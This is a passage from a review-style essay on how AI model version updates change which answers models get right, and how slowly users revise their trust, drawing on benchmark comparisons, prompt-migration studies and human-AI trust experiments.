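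Negative flips, where the old model solved a problem and the new one fails it, were less common when the new model was much better than the old one. This result depends partly on whether flips are counted as a share of all problems or only of those the old model solved. On a set of school maths problems, the update from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 raised accuracy from 3.4% to 30.0%, and only 2.0% of all problems were negative flips. Because Phi 1 had solved so few problems, those flips made up 59% of its correct answers.

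Echterhoff and colleagues also argued that a change from one wrong answer to another matters, because users may have learned to cope with the old one. A user who knows that a model always confuses two products can quickly correct that mistake, but may miss a new one. Neither the compatibility score nor the usual flip rate includes such cases.

### Which successes does an update lose?

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compares five pairs of successive models on six tests. The models are small by current standards, with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). MMLU-Pro and GPQA are multiple-choice tests, GSM8K and MATH contain maths problems, and HumanEval and MBPP contain programming tasks. For each update, the table gives the percentage of items the old model got right that the new model got wrong.

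| Update | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | 29.3 | 41.5 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 12.0 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 29.1 | 29.4 | 8.1 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 10.1 |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | 28.3 | 30.2 | 23.6 | 55.2 | 23.3 | 14.0 |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | 27.4 | 44.9 | 4.2 | 6.1 | 10.4 | 11.7 |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | 24.7 | 47.2 | 4.9 | 17.7 | 25.4 | 12.9 |

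Accuracy rose in 29 of these 30 comparisons. (They treated a sixth update, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, separately because the new model was so much stronger.)

The largest losses are not necessarily the most likely to mislead people. Mistral v0.2 solved only 449 of the 5,000 MATH problems, so a sensible user would not have trusted it with them. Lucky guesses also inflate the GPQA figures, since guessing would get about 25% of those questions right and the old models got only 28% to 33%. The update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 on GSM8K is closer to the situation of someone who relies on a good system. Qwen2.5 got 1,196 problems right, enough to earn a user's trust, and Qwen3 failed on 31 of them.

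Sheng and Lu tested whether any signal could predict which successes would be lost. They scored each signal by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen loss as riskier than a randomly chosen surviving success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The new model's confidence in its answer scored 0.82 to 0.85 on MMLU-Pro but only 0.57 to 0.68 on MATH. Comparing the two models often helped on programming and the harder maths problems, for example by measuring how much more probable the new model's answer was under the new model than under the old one. No signal was best for every task or every update, and combining several rarely beat the best single signal.

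The old model's confidence may matter more to users. If updates mainly lost correct answers that the old model had given with low confidence, careful users might already have been checking those answers. This pattern largely held on MMLU-Pro, where the old model's low confidence scored 0.74 to 0.84 as a predictor of losses. On HumanEval it scored 0.44 to 0.64, so the losses there included many answers that the old model had not given with low confidence. But each update lost only 10 to 17 HumanEval successes, too few for a precise estimate.

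All of these scores require knowing which old answers were right. When Sheng and Lu dropped that requirement, the new model's confidence scored only 0.59 to 0.63 on MMLU-Pro. Many of the signals also come from a model's internal workings, which companies that sell access to their models do not usually reveal.

### Larger commercial models

A commercial model can give different answers to the same question, so a single negative flip may be due to chance. To account for this, Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked three OpenAI models 900 questions, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably worse if the share of correct answers fell by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant. When they randomly shuffled the answers between versions, they almost never found a change using this procedure.

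| Update | Test | Change in average accuracy (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Olympiad maths | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Olympiad maths | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
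| | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Larger models therefore also lose some of the old models' successes, even when their average score improves. But these percentages cannot be converted into compatibility scores, because they are shares of all questions and because a model could get reliably worse on a question by falling from 90% correct to 65%. They also overstate how much changes on easier work, since Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models still gave mixed results. On MMLU-Pro, only 2 of 30 trial questions met that condition, which left little room for an update to change anything.

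Some changes reversed at the next update. In olympiad maths, results changed reliably on 23% of questions between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 and on 24% between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but on only 15% between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who skipped GPT-5.5 would have had less to relearn than someone who used every version. A habit that stops working after one update may work again a few months later.

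Xu and Wu also checked how their results would change with only one answer per question from each model. Across all their comparisons, 175 questions looked like negative flips, but only 87 of those were reliably worse. Another 115 reliably worse questions did not show up as negative flips. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, had found a similar problem after asking small Llama and Qwen models 2,000 questions each, ten times per question. According to Xu and Wu, single answers in that study missed 42% of the reliable changes. Sheng and Lu used one answer per model, with settings that made it repeatable, so the losses they counted may include some questions on which the models' answers would otherwise have varied. Users usually ask a question once, so they cannot tell a one-off bad answer from a lasting change.

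The harm from an update can also depend on whether a person or a program reads the output. Under strict scoring, GPT-5.6 Sol did 3.9 points worse than GPT-5.5 at following instructions, but it did only 0.04 points worse under a looser rule that forgives small formatting differences. A program that expects an exact format could fail after the update, while a person reading the same answers might not notice the change.

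Some of the behavior users learn to expect can't be marked correct or incorrect. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) rated models on nine aspects of conversation. On "advice restraint", or holding back advice, GPT-5 scored 2.44 points below GPT-4.1, while none of its other scores fell by more than 0.77. GPT-5.4 recovered most of the loss. Someone used to GPT-4.1 listening without offering solutions might have had to start asking GPT-5 to do so. This change could upset a well-founded expectation, but a compatibility score would not detect it.

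### Old prompts on new models

Saved prompts often contain workarounds for an earlier model's faults. These workarounds still affect the results after an update, even if the user has forgotten why they wrote them.

Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, ran unchanged prompts on successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama. The models graded how relevant a passage was to a search query, and their grades were compared with human ones. One prompt asked for a grade directly, while the other had the model check the passage against a list of questions first.

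The same update could help or harm users, depending on which prompt they had learned to use. When GPT-5 mini replaced GPT-4o mini, the direct prompt's agreement with the human grades fell from 55.8% to 35.6% on one set of queries and from 60.3% to 38.7% on another. With the list of questions, agreement rose from 39.0% to 45.1% on the first set and from 50.4% to 51.4% on the second.

Yu and colleagues report a negative flip rate of 28.0% for the direct prompt when GPT-5 mini replaced GPT-4o mini, and only 2.3% when Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced Gemini 3.7 Flash. They describe these rates as shares of the cases the old model got right, but that cannot be correct for the GPT update. GPT-4o mini was right at most 60.3% of the time, so losing 28% of its successes would have lowered accuracy by no more than 17 points, but accuracy fell by at least 20. The figure makes sense as a share of all cases,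 which would mean that GPT-5 mini failed on nearly half of the cases GPT-4o mini got right.

Developers' guides explain some reasons old prompts stop working. *Prompt Migration* (2025), which describes how the makers of a business search tool adapted it to new models, quotes OpenAI's guide to GPT-4.1. OpenAI warned that prompts written for other models might not work immediately, because GPT-4.1 follows instructions more closely and infers fewer unstated rules. A prompt that asks for a summary without saying it should be short might therefore need an explicit limit. OpenAI's later advice for GPT-5.5 dealt with the opposite problem, old prompts that spelled out too much. A user who learned to add detail for GPT-4.1 could have been wrong to keep doing so for GPT-5.5.

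To measure how much worse a new model performs with an old prompt, researchers need to compare that prompt with ones written for the new model. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, made this comparison with two image generators, DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3. They gave each of 1,893 people a picture and at least ten attempts to write a prompt that would reproduce it, with a bonus for the best results. They randomly assigned each person a generator without saying which one it was. Software scored how closely the generated images matched the original.

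People using DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher on average than people using DALL-E 2, a modest difference of about 0.19 standard deviations. The researchers then ran the DALL-E 2 prompts on DALL-E 3. Those prompts scored 0.0084 higher than they had on DALL-E 2, but 0.0079 lower than the prompts other people had written for DALL-E 3. The better model therefore accounted for about half of the improvement, and prompts written to suit it accounted for the rest. People using DALL-E 3 wrote prompts that were 24% longer, and most of the extra words seem to have added description. These longer prompts had no clear benefit when run on DALL-E 2.

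Someone who moved to DALL-E 3 and kept their old prompts would do worse than people who had started with DALL-E 3, and that comparison defines negative transfer. But they would see better pictures than before, so they might conclude that the prompts still worked well.

But no one in the experiment switched from one generator to the other. The replayed prompts represent a user who never revises them, while real users can look at the images and try again. Participants improved their prompts by trial and error within a single session of about 20 minutes, so an experienced DALL-E 2 user might have adapted to DALL-E 3 quickly, or even done better than a newcomer because of the practice. Jahani and colleagues could have tested this by switching some participants to DALL-E 3 halfway through. Unrevised prompts are probably riskier when they run inside a program and nobody looks at the output.

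### From lost answers to misled users

Comparisons of model versions show where users could be misled, but not whether users were actually misled. Bansal and colleagues recognised this gap and defined a second kind of compatibility, which depends on the user. An update is compatible with a user's mental model if the new version is right in every case where the user trusts the system and the old version was right.

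In the example of 100 questions, the compatibility score is 0.875 regardless of which 10 answers are negative flips, but the effect on a user depends on which ones they are. Suppose that a user trusts the system on 60 of the 80 questions that the old version got right and checks its answers to all the others. If the negative flips are all among the answers that the user checks, the update does not mislead the user. If they are all among the 60 trusted answers, one in six of those answers is now wrong.

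People also tend to learn how reliable a model is on a kind of task, not on individual questions. The update in the doctor's example was dangerous because its errors all fell on one kind of patient. Scattered negative flips can leave a user's expectations accurate. If a model answers 90% of tax questions correctly both before and after an update, a user who expects that accuracy is still right, even if the model now fails on different questions.

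Few of these comparisons group their questions in a way that a user would recognise. Xu and Wu give results by subject, which suggest that an update can make a model worse at one subject while improving its average. On 57 medical questions, accuracy fell from 71.3% with GPT-5.4 to 68.1% with GPT-5.5, although accuracy on the whole knowledge test rose. Medical accuracy then rose to 74.4% with GPT-5.6 Sol. After changes this small, a doctor's earlier level of trust would still be about right, and with so few questions the changes may not hold for medicine in general. Accuracy in military science fell much further at the first update, from 54.5% to 27.0%, but the test had only four questions on the subject.

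## Experiments in which an AI adviser is updated during use

To find out whether people accept answers that an update has made worse, researchers have to update a system while people rely on it. Bansal and colleagues, who came up with the doctor example, did this with an online game.

### A game with an unreliable adviser

The researchers hired players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Players labeled each of a series of box-like objects on an assembly line as defective or not. An AI adviser named Marvin recommended a label, which players could accept, or they could press a "compute" button, which stood for taking the time to do the task oneself. The button always produced the right label but earned nothing. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents.

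The game assigned the correct labels at random, so players could not learn to recognise a defective object, only when to trust Marvin. Marvin's errors followed a rule. For example, Marvin might be wrong about every blue square and right about everything else. Players saw the outcome of each decision immediately, so they could work out this error boundary by trial and error.

Each game lasted 150 decisions. Marvin was right 80% of the time until the 75th, when an update raised its accuracy to 85%. The update took a different form in each of three groups:

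- **Same boundary:** Marvin's errors still followed the old rule.
- **Compatible boundary:** The update introduced no new errors. If Marvin had been wrong about all blue squares, it might now be wrong only about small ones.
- **Incompatible boundary:** Marvin was now wrong about some objects that it used to get right.

Players' results improved as they learned the original boundary, then levelled off. The incompatible update disrupted their performance, and they had to learn again where Marvin failed. Their results ended up below the level that Bansal and colleagues expected without an update, even though Marvin had become more accurate. Players who received the compatible update exceeded that level.

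The no-update level was an extrapolation, because all three groups received an update during the game. The incompatible update did more harm than the graph shows if players would have kept improving with the old version, and less if they would have become tired or careless.

The contrast between the compatible and incompatible groups does not depend on the extrapolation. Both groups had the same practice and the same gain in accuracy, and in both the new boundary involved three features of an object instead of two. The groups most likely differed because of where the new errors fell.

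Even this contrast does not establish negative transfer, because every group that used the 85% version had first played with the old one. Players with the compatible update could keep using what they had learned, while the others may only have lost that advantage and performed about as well as beginners would.

### What an outdated rule costs

The payoffs determine when an experienced player would do worse than a beginner. One accepted error cancels the earnings from four correct answers, so accepting advice is profitable only if it is right more than 80% of the time. Before the update, a player who always accepted the advice would earn nothing on average, as would a player who always computed the answer. A player who knew the boundary between right and wrong recommendations would accept the 80% that were right and compute the rest, earning 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents per decision.

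Suppose that this player keeps using the old rule after the update. Let *x* be the percentage of all decisions in which the new version is wrong and the player trusts it. Then:

earnings per decision = [(80 − *x*) × 4 − *x* × 16] ÷ 100 = 3.2 − 0.2*x* cents

The new version is wrong 15% of the time, so *x* can be anything from 0 to 15.

| Player's strategy after the update | Average earnings per decision |
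|---|---|
| Knows the new boundary | 3.4 cents |
| Keeps the old rule, and no errors fall where the player trusts Marvin | 3.2 cents |
| Keeps the old rule, and a third of the errors fall there | 2.2 cents |
| Keeps the old rule, and all the errors fall there | 0.2 cents |
| Accepts everything | 1.0 cent |
| Computes everything | 0 cents |

In the worst case, accuracy rises by five points and the experienced player's earnings fall by 94%. A beginner who blindly accepted everything would earn five times as much. The experienced player earns less than that beginner whenever *x* is more than 11, but never less than a cautious beginner who computes everything. As in the doctor's case, whether this counts as negative transfer depends on what newcomers do.

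The payoffs also made it hard for players to gain from an incompatible update within the game. With 75 decisions left, a player who knew the old boundary could expect to earn $2.40 without an update. After an update, a player who knew the new boundary perfectly could expect $2.55, only 15 cents more. Accepting one wrong answer cost 16 cents, so even a player who learned the whole new boundary from one mistake would end up a cent behind.

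In a longer game, players could recover what the update cost them. A player who made five costly mistakes while relearning would lose 80 cents and, gaining 0.2 cents per decision from the update, would need 400 decisions to earn it back. An update is therefore more likely to leave users worse off if another soon replaces it. However, not all real players had learned the old boundary perfectly, and those who still accepted too much advice had more to gain from a more accurate Marvin.

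### Which errors people learn to expect

An update can only upset expectations that people have formed. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) used the same game without an update to find out what kinds of error boundary people can learn. They hired 25 workers for each version.

One worker's choices show how gradual this learning can be. Marvin was wrong about small circles of any colour. After accepting a wrong answer about a small red circle, the worker began to override Marvin on small red circles but still accepted its advice on small blue ones. After more losses, the worker began to override those too. The worker then wrongly accepted Marvin's advice on one more small red circle before apparently realising that colour did not matter. The worker made most of the mistakes in the first 45 rounds.

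Players earned less when they had to remember two separate rules, such as "red squares or small circles", than when there was only one. They also generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible explanations for each error.

Randomness made the boundary even harder to learn. In some games, Marvin was always right outside the boundary but was wrong only 85% or 70% of the time inside it. Players' choices still improved with practice. In another version, Marvin was wrong 85% of the time inside the boundary and 15% of the time outside it. Players improved very little in this version, and even late in the game only about half made the best choice. They also had less reason to learn, because accepting advice outside the boundary was now worth an average of 1 cent instead of 4.

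These results probably overstate how well people learn, because Bansal and colleagues discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers. They did this to remove those who were not really trying, but it may also have removed people who tried and could not find the rule.

The experiment suggests that users are most at risk from an incompatible update when the old version's errors followed a simple pattern. Users can learn such a pattern well enough to stop checking answers that fall outside it. Language models' errors are usually less regular, so their users may form only loose expectations, such as that a model summarizes well but is poor at arithmetic, and a few scattered new errors would not change these.

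Partial learning can also protect people by accident. A player who wrongly believed that Marvin failed on all small objects would compute more often than necessary. If an update then moved the errors from small circles to small squares, that player would do no worse than before, while a player who had learned the exact rule would start accepting wrong answers.

### Changes that people miss

Marvin's players lost money each time they accepted one of its new errors, so they could hardly miss them. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) tested whether people notice a change without such feedback. They asked 252 participants to identify people in American Civil War portraits, using software that returned a ranked list of similar faces. Each participant did eight searches. For each search, the software randomly used either a face-recognition model from 2017 or a more accurate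 one from 2021. After every search but the first, participants judged whether the model had changed since the previous search.

They were right 48.9% of the time, about the same as guessing, even though the screen showed how many faces each search returned. The old model returned about 378 on average and the new one about 20. Most searches used a different portrait from the one before, which may have made it hard to tell whether a change in results came from a new model or a new problem, a difficulty that users of real systems also have.

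Mohanty and colleagues report that people recognised a change 57% of the time and recognised that nothing had changed 38% of the time, so they reported a change in 62% of the cases where there was none. They seem to have leaned towards answering "different" whether or not anything had changed.

The better model helped only a little. People found 63% of the correct matches in its results, compared with 56% for the old model, and were no better at rejecting false ones. Mohanty and colleagues suggest that people failed to adapt their strategy because they did not know about the change. The experiment cannot confirm this, because it had no comparison group that knew. It also does not test negative transfer, since eight searches with randomly alternating models gave people little chance to form habits with either. It is mainly useful as evidence for Ferrario and Hatherley's argument that users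 may not notice an update, even one that greatly changes the output.

### When people know about the update

Users can know that a model has changed without knowing what to expect from it. In a second study, Mohanty and colleagues followed ten experienced users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying Civil War portraits, for two weeks. The site had added the new model alongside the old one, and users could switch between them. They preferred the new model for 54 photographs and the old one for 27, and chose both for 19.

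The users knew the model had been updated and could compare the versions whenever they liked, but they did not arrive at a shared or reliable account of what had changed. Some thought the new model was better at matching facial details, while another trusted the old one to consider a wider range of features. Two people thought the old model was slower, although both models took equally long. Another suspected that the new model was reading words written on the photographs.

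Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, examined whether a surprising update makes people less willing to take advice. In one experiment, participants judged whether mushrooms were poisonous, and in two others they predicted whether borrowers would default on loans. An AI model gave its prediction for each of 30 cases and highlighted the two features that had contributed most to it. After 15 cases, Wang and Yin announced an update. For some participants, the highlighted features then followed the old pattern, while for others one or both usually changed. Within each experiment, all participants saw the same predictions.

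Across the three experiments, which produced valid data from 1,167 people, changing the explanations had no reliable effect on how often people followed the advice. It did affect what people said about the AI in the loan experiments, where they had their own ideas about what should matter. Satisfaction rose by about 0.4 standard deviations, relative to that of people whose explanations had not changed, when the highlighted features went from apparently irrelevant ones, such as the month of the loan, to sensible ones, such as income, and fell by about the same amount when the change went the other way.

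Many participants may not have had firm expectations for the update to violate. Before the update, only 330 of the 1,167 correctly answered all three questions about the patterns in the AI's predictions. Wang and Yin found no reliable effect on whether these people followed the AI's advice either. However, each experiment included only about 100 of them, divided between three groups, so the analysis could easily have missed a small effect.

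It was also reasonable for participants to keep following the advice, since nothing in the predictions themselves suggested that they had become worse, and nobody told participants which ones were right. The result suggests that people do not abandon an adviser merely because its reasons have changed. It does not show whether they would stop following advice that had become less accurate.

People who noticed a larger change in the explanations also tended to think the update had made the AI more accurate, although they had no feedback to support this belief. Wang and Yin suggest that people expect updates to be improvements, so they take a bigger change as a sign of a bigger improvement.

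Such optimism is risky if an update makes a system worse. Solomon and colleagues report that users often keep trusting a system after it gets worse, citing a 2020 study by Zhang and colleagues. But they give no figures, and the study is hard to find under the title they cite, so this finding should carry little weight.

Solomon and colleagues' own experiment provides better evidence. They asked 280 people to correct the moves of a software agent that collected coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. After each of five rounds of corrections, the software offered an updated agent, and most participants could accept or reject it after watching the old and new agents side by side. The researchers had told them that an update could make the agent worse.

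When an update made the agent worse across a set of 18 boards, people who watched the agent before and after the update on the board they had just corrected chose the better version only 42% of the time. People who watched both versions on a board where the versions' scores differed most chose correctly 73% of the time.

Blind faith in updates could explain the lower figure, but so could the fact that people saw the updated agent on only the corrected board. In a group that received every update automatically, 74% of updates improved the agent on that board, but only 65% improved it across all the boards. A worse agent could therefore look better to the people using it. Someone who tests a new chatbot only on a favourite question could likewise miss that it has become worse at answering others.

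### Language models and prompting habits

None of these experiments updated a language model while people were using it. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) examines what happened when people changed models on their own. It analyses records of about 140,000 conversations that 7,955 users had on a chatbot website between April 2023 and May 2024. The site offered GPT-3.5 and later added GPT-4 through a separate entrance.

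Zhu and colleagues separated what users asked for from how they phrased it. Users settled into a pattern of phrasing within a handful of conversations and kept returning to wording from their earliest ones, even as their tasks varied. But after moving to GPT-4, they began to vary their phrasing again.

This is encouraging, because people who experiment after a change are more likely to discover that an old workaround is no longer useful. But users chose when to try GPT-4, and they may have done so when they were already inclined to experiment. They also knew that they had changed models, a cue that users don't get when a model is updated under the same name and accessed in the same way. The records that Zhu and colleagues analysed show how people phrased their requests, but not whether the old phrasing would have produced worse answers from the new model.

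### From the game to real advisers

Bansal's game remains the most direct test of an incompatible update, but several of its features probably exaggerate the harm. Players could not draw on expertise, because the labels were random. A doctor, by contrast, may reject a strange prediction about an elderly patient on medical grounds, regardless of the system's record on such patients. The team planned to extend the game to users with varying expertise, according to Microsoft's article about the research, *Creating better AI partners* (2019).

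The incompatible update could also be more disruptive than a typical one. In the worst example in the table, the new version fails on 19% of the cases the old one got right. When Sheng and Lu compared Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 on school maths problems, the figure was only 2.6%. With the game's payoffs, a loss of that size would reduce an experienced player's earnings from 3.2 cents to about 2.8. However, some of the other updates Sheng and Lu studied lost more than 19% on harder tests.

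The size of the penalty matters too. If a wrong answer cost 4 cents instead of 16, a player who kept the old rule in the worst case would earn 2 cents per decision instead of 0.2. The original payoffs suit decisions in which the harm from an error greatly outweighs the time saved by accepting advice. They are less suitable for someone who asks a chatbot for ideas and can ignore the bad ones.

In other respects, the game may make the problem look smaller than it is. Its players learned of every mistake immediately. They also saw mistakes often, because a version that is wrong 15% of the time makes an error about once every seven decisions. The doctor's updated system is wrong only 2% of the time, about once every 50 patients. If changing someone's mind took three unexpected mistakes, the player would need about 20 decisions and the doctor about 150.

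The doctor would also have to recognise the surprises. The doctor may not know for a month whether a patient has returned to hospital, and by then has advised many others. Some errors may never be discovered. If the system wrongly predicts that an elderly patient will return, the doctor enrols the patient in the support programme, the patient stays well, and the programme appears to have worked.

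## Experiments on how quickly people revise their trust in an AI

How many mistakes it takes to change a user's mind depends on trust inertia, the tendency of trust to stay near its earlier level after a system's performance changes. John Lee and Neville Moray measured this inertia in 1992 with a simulated pasteurisation plant. Participants ran two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control by hand or automatically.

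*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes an experiment in which participants completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, rating their trust on a ten-point scale after each one. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose slightly while the pumps worked and fell sharply after each fault.

Lee and Moray modelled each rating using the previous rating, the plant's output and whether a fault had occurred. In simplified form:

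trust now = (*a* × trust before) + effect of current output − effect of a current fault

The larger *a* is, the greater the inertia. If *a* were 0.8, a fault that lowered trust by 2 points would leave it 1.6 points lower one trial later and about 0.7 points lower after five trials, even if the pump had worked perfectly since. In their review *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) report that a time-series equation from Lee and Moray (1994) accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in how much operators relied on the automation.

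Some slowness to revise trust is sensible, because a single fault is weak evidence about a machine that has worked for weeks. It becomes a problem after a lasting change, because users still judge the system by how it behaved before.

Trust in the plant's automation also did not fully recover when its reliability improved. Lee and See suggest that operators who had switched to manual control could no longer see how well the automation worked. Likewise, someone who has stopped giving a chatbot arithmetic problems will not see that an update has made it reliable at them.

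### Unannounced changes in reliability

Hutchinson and colleagues studied longer-lasting changes in three experiments. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues later reanalysed these experiments in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (2024). The 260 participants, all students, classified ships with help from an automated adviser. After each decision, they learned whether the adviser had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right next time. Nobody warned them when its reliability changed.

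In the first experiment, the adviser was right 90% of the time for one group and 60% for the other. After 40 decisions, it became 75% reliable for both groups and stayed there for the remaining 80. In another experiment, reliability switched between 95% and 55% every 40 decisions. On average across the experiments, people's estimates moved towards the true reliability but lagged behind it and did not fully catch up.

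The first experiment closely resembles a silent model update. Both groups ended up with the same adviser and differed only in what they had seen before. But no group started with the adviser at 75%.

The most recent result had a large effect on people's estimates, which suggests that they did not weigh all their experience equally. The delta rule, one of the models that Strickland and colleagues considered, moves the estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new result, so older results gradually count for less. If people weigh all results equally, each additional month of good service makes them slower to notice when an update has made the system worse. Under the delta rule, a user who has seen 1,000 good results adapts about as fast as one who has seen 100.

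### One assistant, three tasks

People also carry trust from one use of an AI to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 people a simulated assistant for three kinds of task. The researchers scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time when finding grammatical errors, 60% when planning a day's travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Each person did ten trials of each task, in an order that varied between people. On each trial, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

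People carried part of their belief about the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. If their estimate was 10 percentage points higher at the end of one task, it was about 3 points higher at the start of the next, or about 4 in a simpler analysis. Using the lower figure, someone who finished a task believing that the AI was 90% accurate would start the next with an estimate 18 points higher than someone who finished at 30%.

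Some of this pattern could reflect personality, because a person who gives generous ratings in one task will probably do so in the next. But experience with the AI probably carried over too. The main analysis allowed for stable differences between people, and in a model that left out their stated beliefs, the AI's actual accuracy in one task also predicted their expectations in the next.

Biswas and colleagues regard a complete reset as the rational standard because the tasks were unrelated, but this seems too strict, since the same assistant performed all three. An AI that keeps missing grammatical errors gives its user some reason to doubt its travel plans. Lee and See report that in the plant experiments, where each controller was a separate device, a fault in one did not reduce trust in the others. People may generalise more when everything comes from one assistant, and they have even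 more reason to do so when an updated model keeps the same name and screen.

The second finding concerns learning within a task. Before each task, participants stated what they would believe after one correct answer and after one wrong answer. The researchers used these responses to estimate how many past results each starting belief was equivalent to. Suppose someone expects the AI to be right 70% of the time, and that belief is equivalent to ten past results, seven of them correct. Under Bayes' rule, which determines how far new evidence should change a belief, a wrong answer counts as an eleventh result, so the estimate falls to 7 ÷ 11, or about 64%.

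People moved in the direction that Bayes' rule requires, but only about half as far. In this example, they would have dropped to about 67%. They moved 52% of the Bayesian step in the strictest analysis and 47% to 49% in the others. These percentages depend on those hypothetical answers, however. If people overestimate how much one result would sway them, the calculated Bayesian step is too large and their real revisions look too small.

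### Not revising and revising too little

An average of one half could mean that people revise their trust halfway each time, or that they sometimes revise it fully and sometimes not at all. In August 2026, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju reanalysed the same data in *The Belief Update Gate* to distinguish between the two.

After the result, 67.3% of reported beliefs were exactly the same as before, and 76.4% had changed by less than five points. Across all reports that could be compared with Bayes' rule, people moved 49% as far as the rule required. Among reports that changed at all, the figure was 95%, so the apparent caution in updating came largely from reports that did not change.

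That does not mean people learn almost perfectly whenever they learn. Biswas and colleagues warn that a person's belief can change while their reported answer stays the same. Someone who answers only in multiples of ten, and whose belief falls by two points after each of five results, could report no change four times and then a drop of ten points. The analysis would count four failures to revise and one large revision, even though the belief fell steadily. Strickland and colleagues cite research suggesting that reported probabilities may jump suddenly because changing an answer takes more effort than leaving it alone.

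Rounding doesn't explain well why some people never changed their answer within a task in all 30 trials. The results they saw were about as surprising as everyone else's, so they had about as much reason to revise their beliefs. By the end of a task, their estimates were off by an average of 30 points, compared with 21 for people who changed at least one answer. Some may not have been paying attention to the question.

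Bigger surprises made people more likely to change their reports. But for equally surprising results, people who already had a high opinion of the AI were less likely to change theirs. Measures of AI literacy and general trust in automation did not predict who would keep the same report throughout a task.

After an AI is updated, a user who revises their beliefs about it too little will still get closer to the truth with each result they check, but one who doesn't revise them at all could keep an outdated belief through many mistakes, then abandon it after a striking one.

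### Whether failures count for more

Yang and colleagues tested how much a single result changes people's trust in an automated aid. They showed 75 people a series of pictures, then 40 pairs, and asked them to pick the picture in each pair that they had seen before. The aid, which was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, recommended an answer. After learning whether their final choice was correct, participants rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

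| What happened | Average change in trust |
|---|---|
| Person wrong at first, aid wrong, final answer wrong | −4.2 |
| Person right at first, aid wrong, final answer wrong | −5.0 |
| Person right at first, aid wrong, final answer right | −3.7 |
| Person wrong at first, aid right, final answer wrong | +1.6 |
| Person wrong at first, aid right, final answer right | +1.9 |
| Person right at first, aid right, final answer right | +1.2 |

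A failure moved trust roughly three times as much as a success. An unbiased learner would show a similar asymmetry, though researchers often call it a negativity bias. If you expect an aid to be right 80% of the time, a success differs from your expectation by 20 points and a failure by 80, so under Bayes' rule the failure counts four times as much.

A fairer test compares successes and failures that are equally surprising. In their reanalysis, Biswas and colleagues found that people in this comparison were slightly less likely to change their reports after a success than after a failure (odds ratio 0.88). This is some evidence that failures affect trust more than successes do, but the effect is small. It could also arise because people who already give high ratings have little room to raise them.

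The ratings in the table also depended on whether people followed the aid's advice, not just on how well the aid performed. When people had first chosen correctly, bad advice lowered their rating of the aid by 5.0 points if they followed it and by 3.7 if they did not. This could slow learning after an update, because careful users who catch a new error may reduce their trust in the system less than they should.

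### How long outdated trust could last

Slow revision of trust does harm only if trust affects whether people accept the AI's answers. In *Adjust for Trust* by Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), doctors diagnosed a series of 30 patients with help from a simulated AI and rated their trust in it after each one. When the AI disagreed with their first diagnosis and was wrong, they switched to its answer 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. When the AI disagreed and was right, they kept their own diagnosis 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% otherwise. The researchers did not assign trust at random, so doctors who trusted the AI more may also have been less sure of themselves.

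A calculation shows how long misplaced trust might last. Suppose a user has seen an AI succeed in 95 of 100 uses, and an update reduces its success rate to 80%. The user checks answers routinely only if they expect the AI to be right less than 90% of the time. If they give their past experience the weight of *W* uses and then see *n* results from the new version, their estimate will on average be:

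estimate = (0.95*W* + 0.8*n*) ÷ (*W* + *n*)

It reaches 90% when *n*, the number of new results, is half of *W*, the weight given to past uses. A user who treats the new version as the same system gives all 100 past uses full weight and needs 50 new results. A user who gives the past the weight of only 10 uses needs 5.

The user has to see whether each of these results is right or wrong. A user who checks only one answer in five needs 250 uses to see 50 results. The new version makes about 50 errors in those 250 uses, and the user misses about 40 of them. The table also includes a user who updates only half as far as Bayes' rule requires, as people did on average in the experiment with three tasks.

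| Weight given to past experience | Revision | Checked results needed | Uses, if one in five is checked | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 uses | Full | 50 | 250 | 40 |
| 100 uses | Half | 200 | 1,000 | 160 |
| 10 uses | Full | 5 | 25 | 4 |
| 10 uses | Half | 20 | 100 | 16 |

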